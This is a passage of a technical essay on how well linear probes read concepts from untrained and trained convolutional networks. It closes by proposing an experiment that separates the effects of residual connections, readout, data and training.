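Experiments with untrained networks confirm that random filters help. Alain and Bengio also probed a small plain network for MNIST's handwritten digits, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Before the network was trained, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across its layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. Since the weights were random, neither the linear last layer nor gradient descent can explain the improvement.

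Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, did the same for concepts in AlexNet and a 50-layer ResNet. One of their datasets shows large letters made of small copies of another letter, where the large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. Linear classifiers could identify either from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet with over 60% accuracy, when guessing would give 4.3%. In the untrained ResNet, accuracy was only about 25%.

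The untrained plain network did much better than the untrained residual one. The residual connections didn't give the ResNet better concept directions before training, but this doesn't show that they did any harm, because the ResNet is also much deeper.

Hermann and Lampinen's other dataset shows single objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. Colour was perfectly readable from the last convolutional layer of the untrained AlexNet; shape was the next most readable, then texture. They then trained networks to recognise one of the three properties. That property became easier to read, unless it was already perfectly readable. The other two became harder to read but could still be read with above-chance accuracy.

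Training can make a concept harder for a linear probe to read, even when the concept helps predict the label. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, colour remained almost perfectly readable in AlexNet, but shape became harder to read from the last convolutional layer than it was before training. In general, the networks favoured whichever property was easier to read before training. A linear probe's accuracy on a trained network therefore means little without its accuracy on the same network with random weights for comparison.

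Random filters may make many concepts readable from a whole layer, but training seems necessary for single units to detect objects. As noted earlier, object and part detectors began to appear in AlexNet's conv5 only at about 10,000 training iterations. Bau and colleagues list an AlexNet with random weights among the networks they dissected, but don't discuss a count of detectors for it.

The number of detectors, like their kinds, depends on the training task. MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* appears to describe an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, and its *48/256 units covering 21 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* appears to describe the network that predicts sounds. If so, the same layer detected almost three times as many concepts after training on scene labels as after training on sounds.

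### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A deciding experiment would train networks with the same data, depth, width and objective, and change one possible cause at a time. The coloured, textured shapes of Hermann and Lampinen would make good images, because the researcher controls every concept. Small versions of the 18-layer plain and residual networks of He and colleagues would make good architectures. The experiment needs four comparisons:

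1. *Addition.* Train each network with and without residual connections.
2. *Readout.* Compute the scores linearly from the last convolutional block in some networks, and put two nonlinear layers in between in others.
3. *Data.* Ask some networks for shape and colour separately and give others one category for each combination. Also vary the images, for example by drawing red objects dark on a light background and blue ones light on a dark background. Changing a circle to a square then shifts the brightness in opposite directions for the two colours.
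4. *Training.* Measure every network before training and at many points during it.

Texture should never determine the label in these networks, so that it plays the part of stripes in an ImageNet classifier.

Probe accuracy alone would not be enough, since it measures only readability. For composability, one could train a probe for shape on red objects and test it on blue ones. If the readings are roughly normally distributed, Yang and colleagues show that its error on blue objects is about

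Φ(−alignment · ‖u_blue‖ / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the blue objects' readings. If ‖u_blue‖/2σ is 2, the error is 2% for an alignment of 1, 16% for 0.5 and 50% for 0. For steering, one could repeat the test suggested earlier for stripes and horses, this time adding the shape vector from red objects to blue ones.

If residual addition matters, removing it should lower alignment and make steering less reliable, whatever the readout and labels. If the linear readout matters, the two extra nonlinear layers should make the labelled concepts harder to read just before those layers, in both plain and residual networks. If the data matter most, changing the images or labels should have a larger effect than removing the addition. If texture is as readable before training as after it, that would be evidence against the training and readout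 explanations for texture.

The residual networks may learn faster, so it would be fairer to compare networks at the same accuracy than after the same amount of training. Measuring both before and after each ReLU would show whether the plain networks' directions are worse or only seem worse because of where they are measured.

Matching the depth that the networks actually use is harder. Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 fully connected layers, deliberately too deep to train normally, and added one long skip connection around the first half. The network then learned to classify digits, but probes detected no useful signal in the bypassed half. A residual network might likewise leave some of its blocks almost idle, and so effectively use fewer layers than its plain counterpart. Removing each block in turn and measuring the loss of accuracy would reveal this.

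Skip connections can also influence how often a direction's effect changes. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) compared very small networks, each with five hidden layers of four units. The ones with skip connections divided their input space into more linear regions, like the polytopes described earlier, both before and throughout training. A steering vector might therefore work over shorter distances in such networks. But neighbouring regions usually behave alike, so the deciding experiment should measure the effect of steps along the direction rather than count regions.
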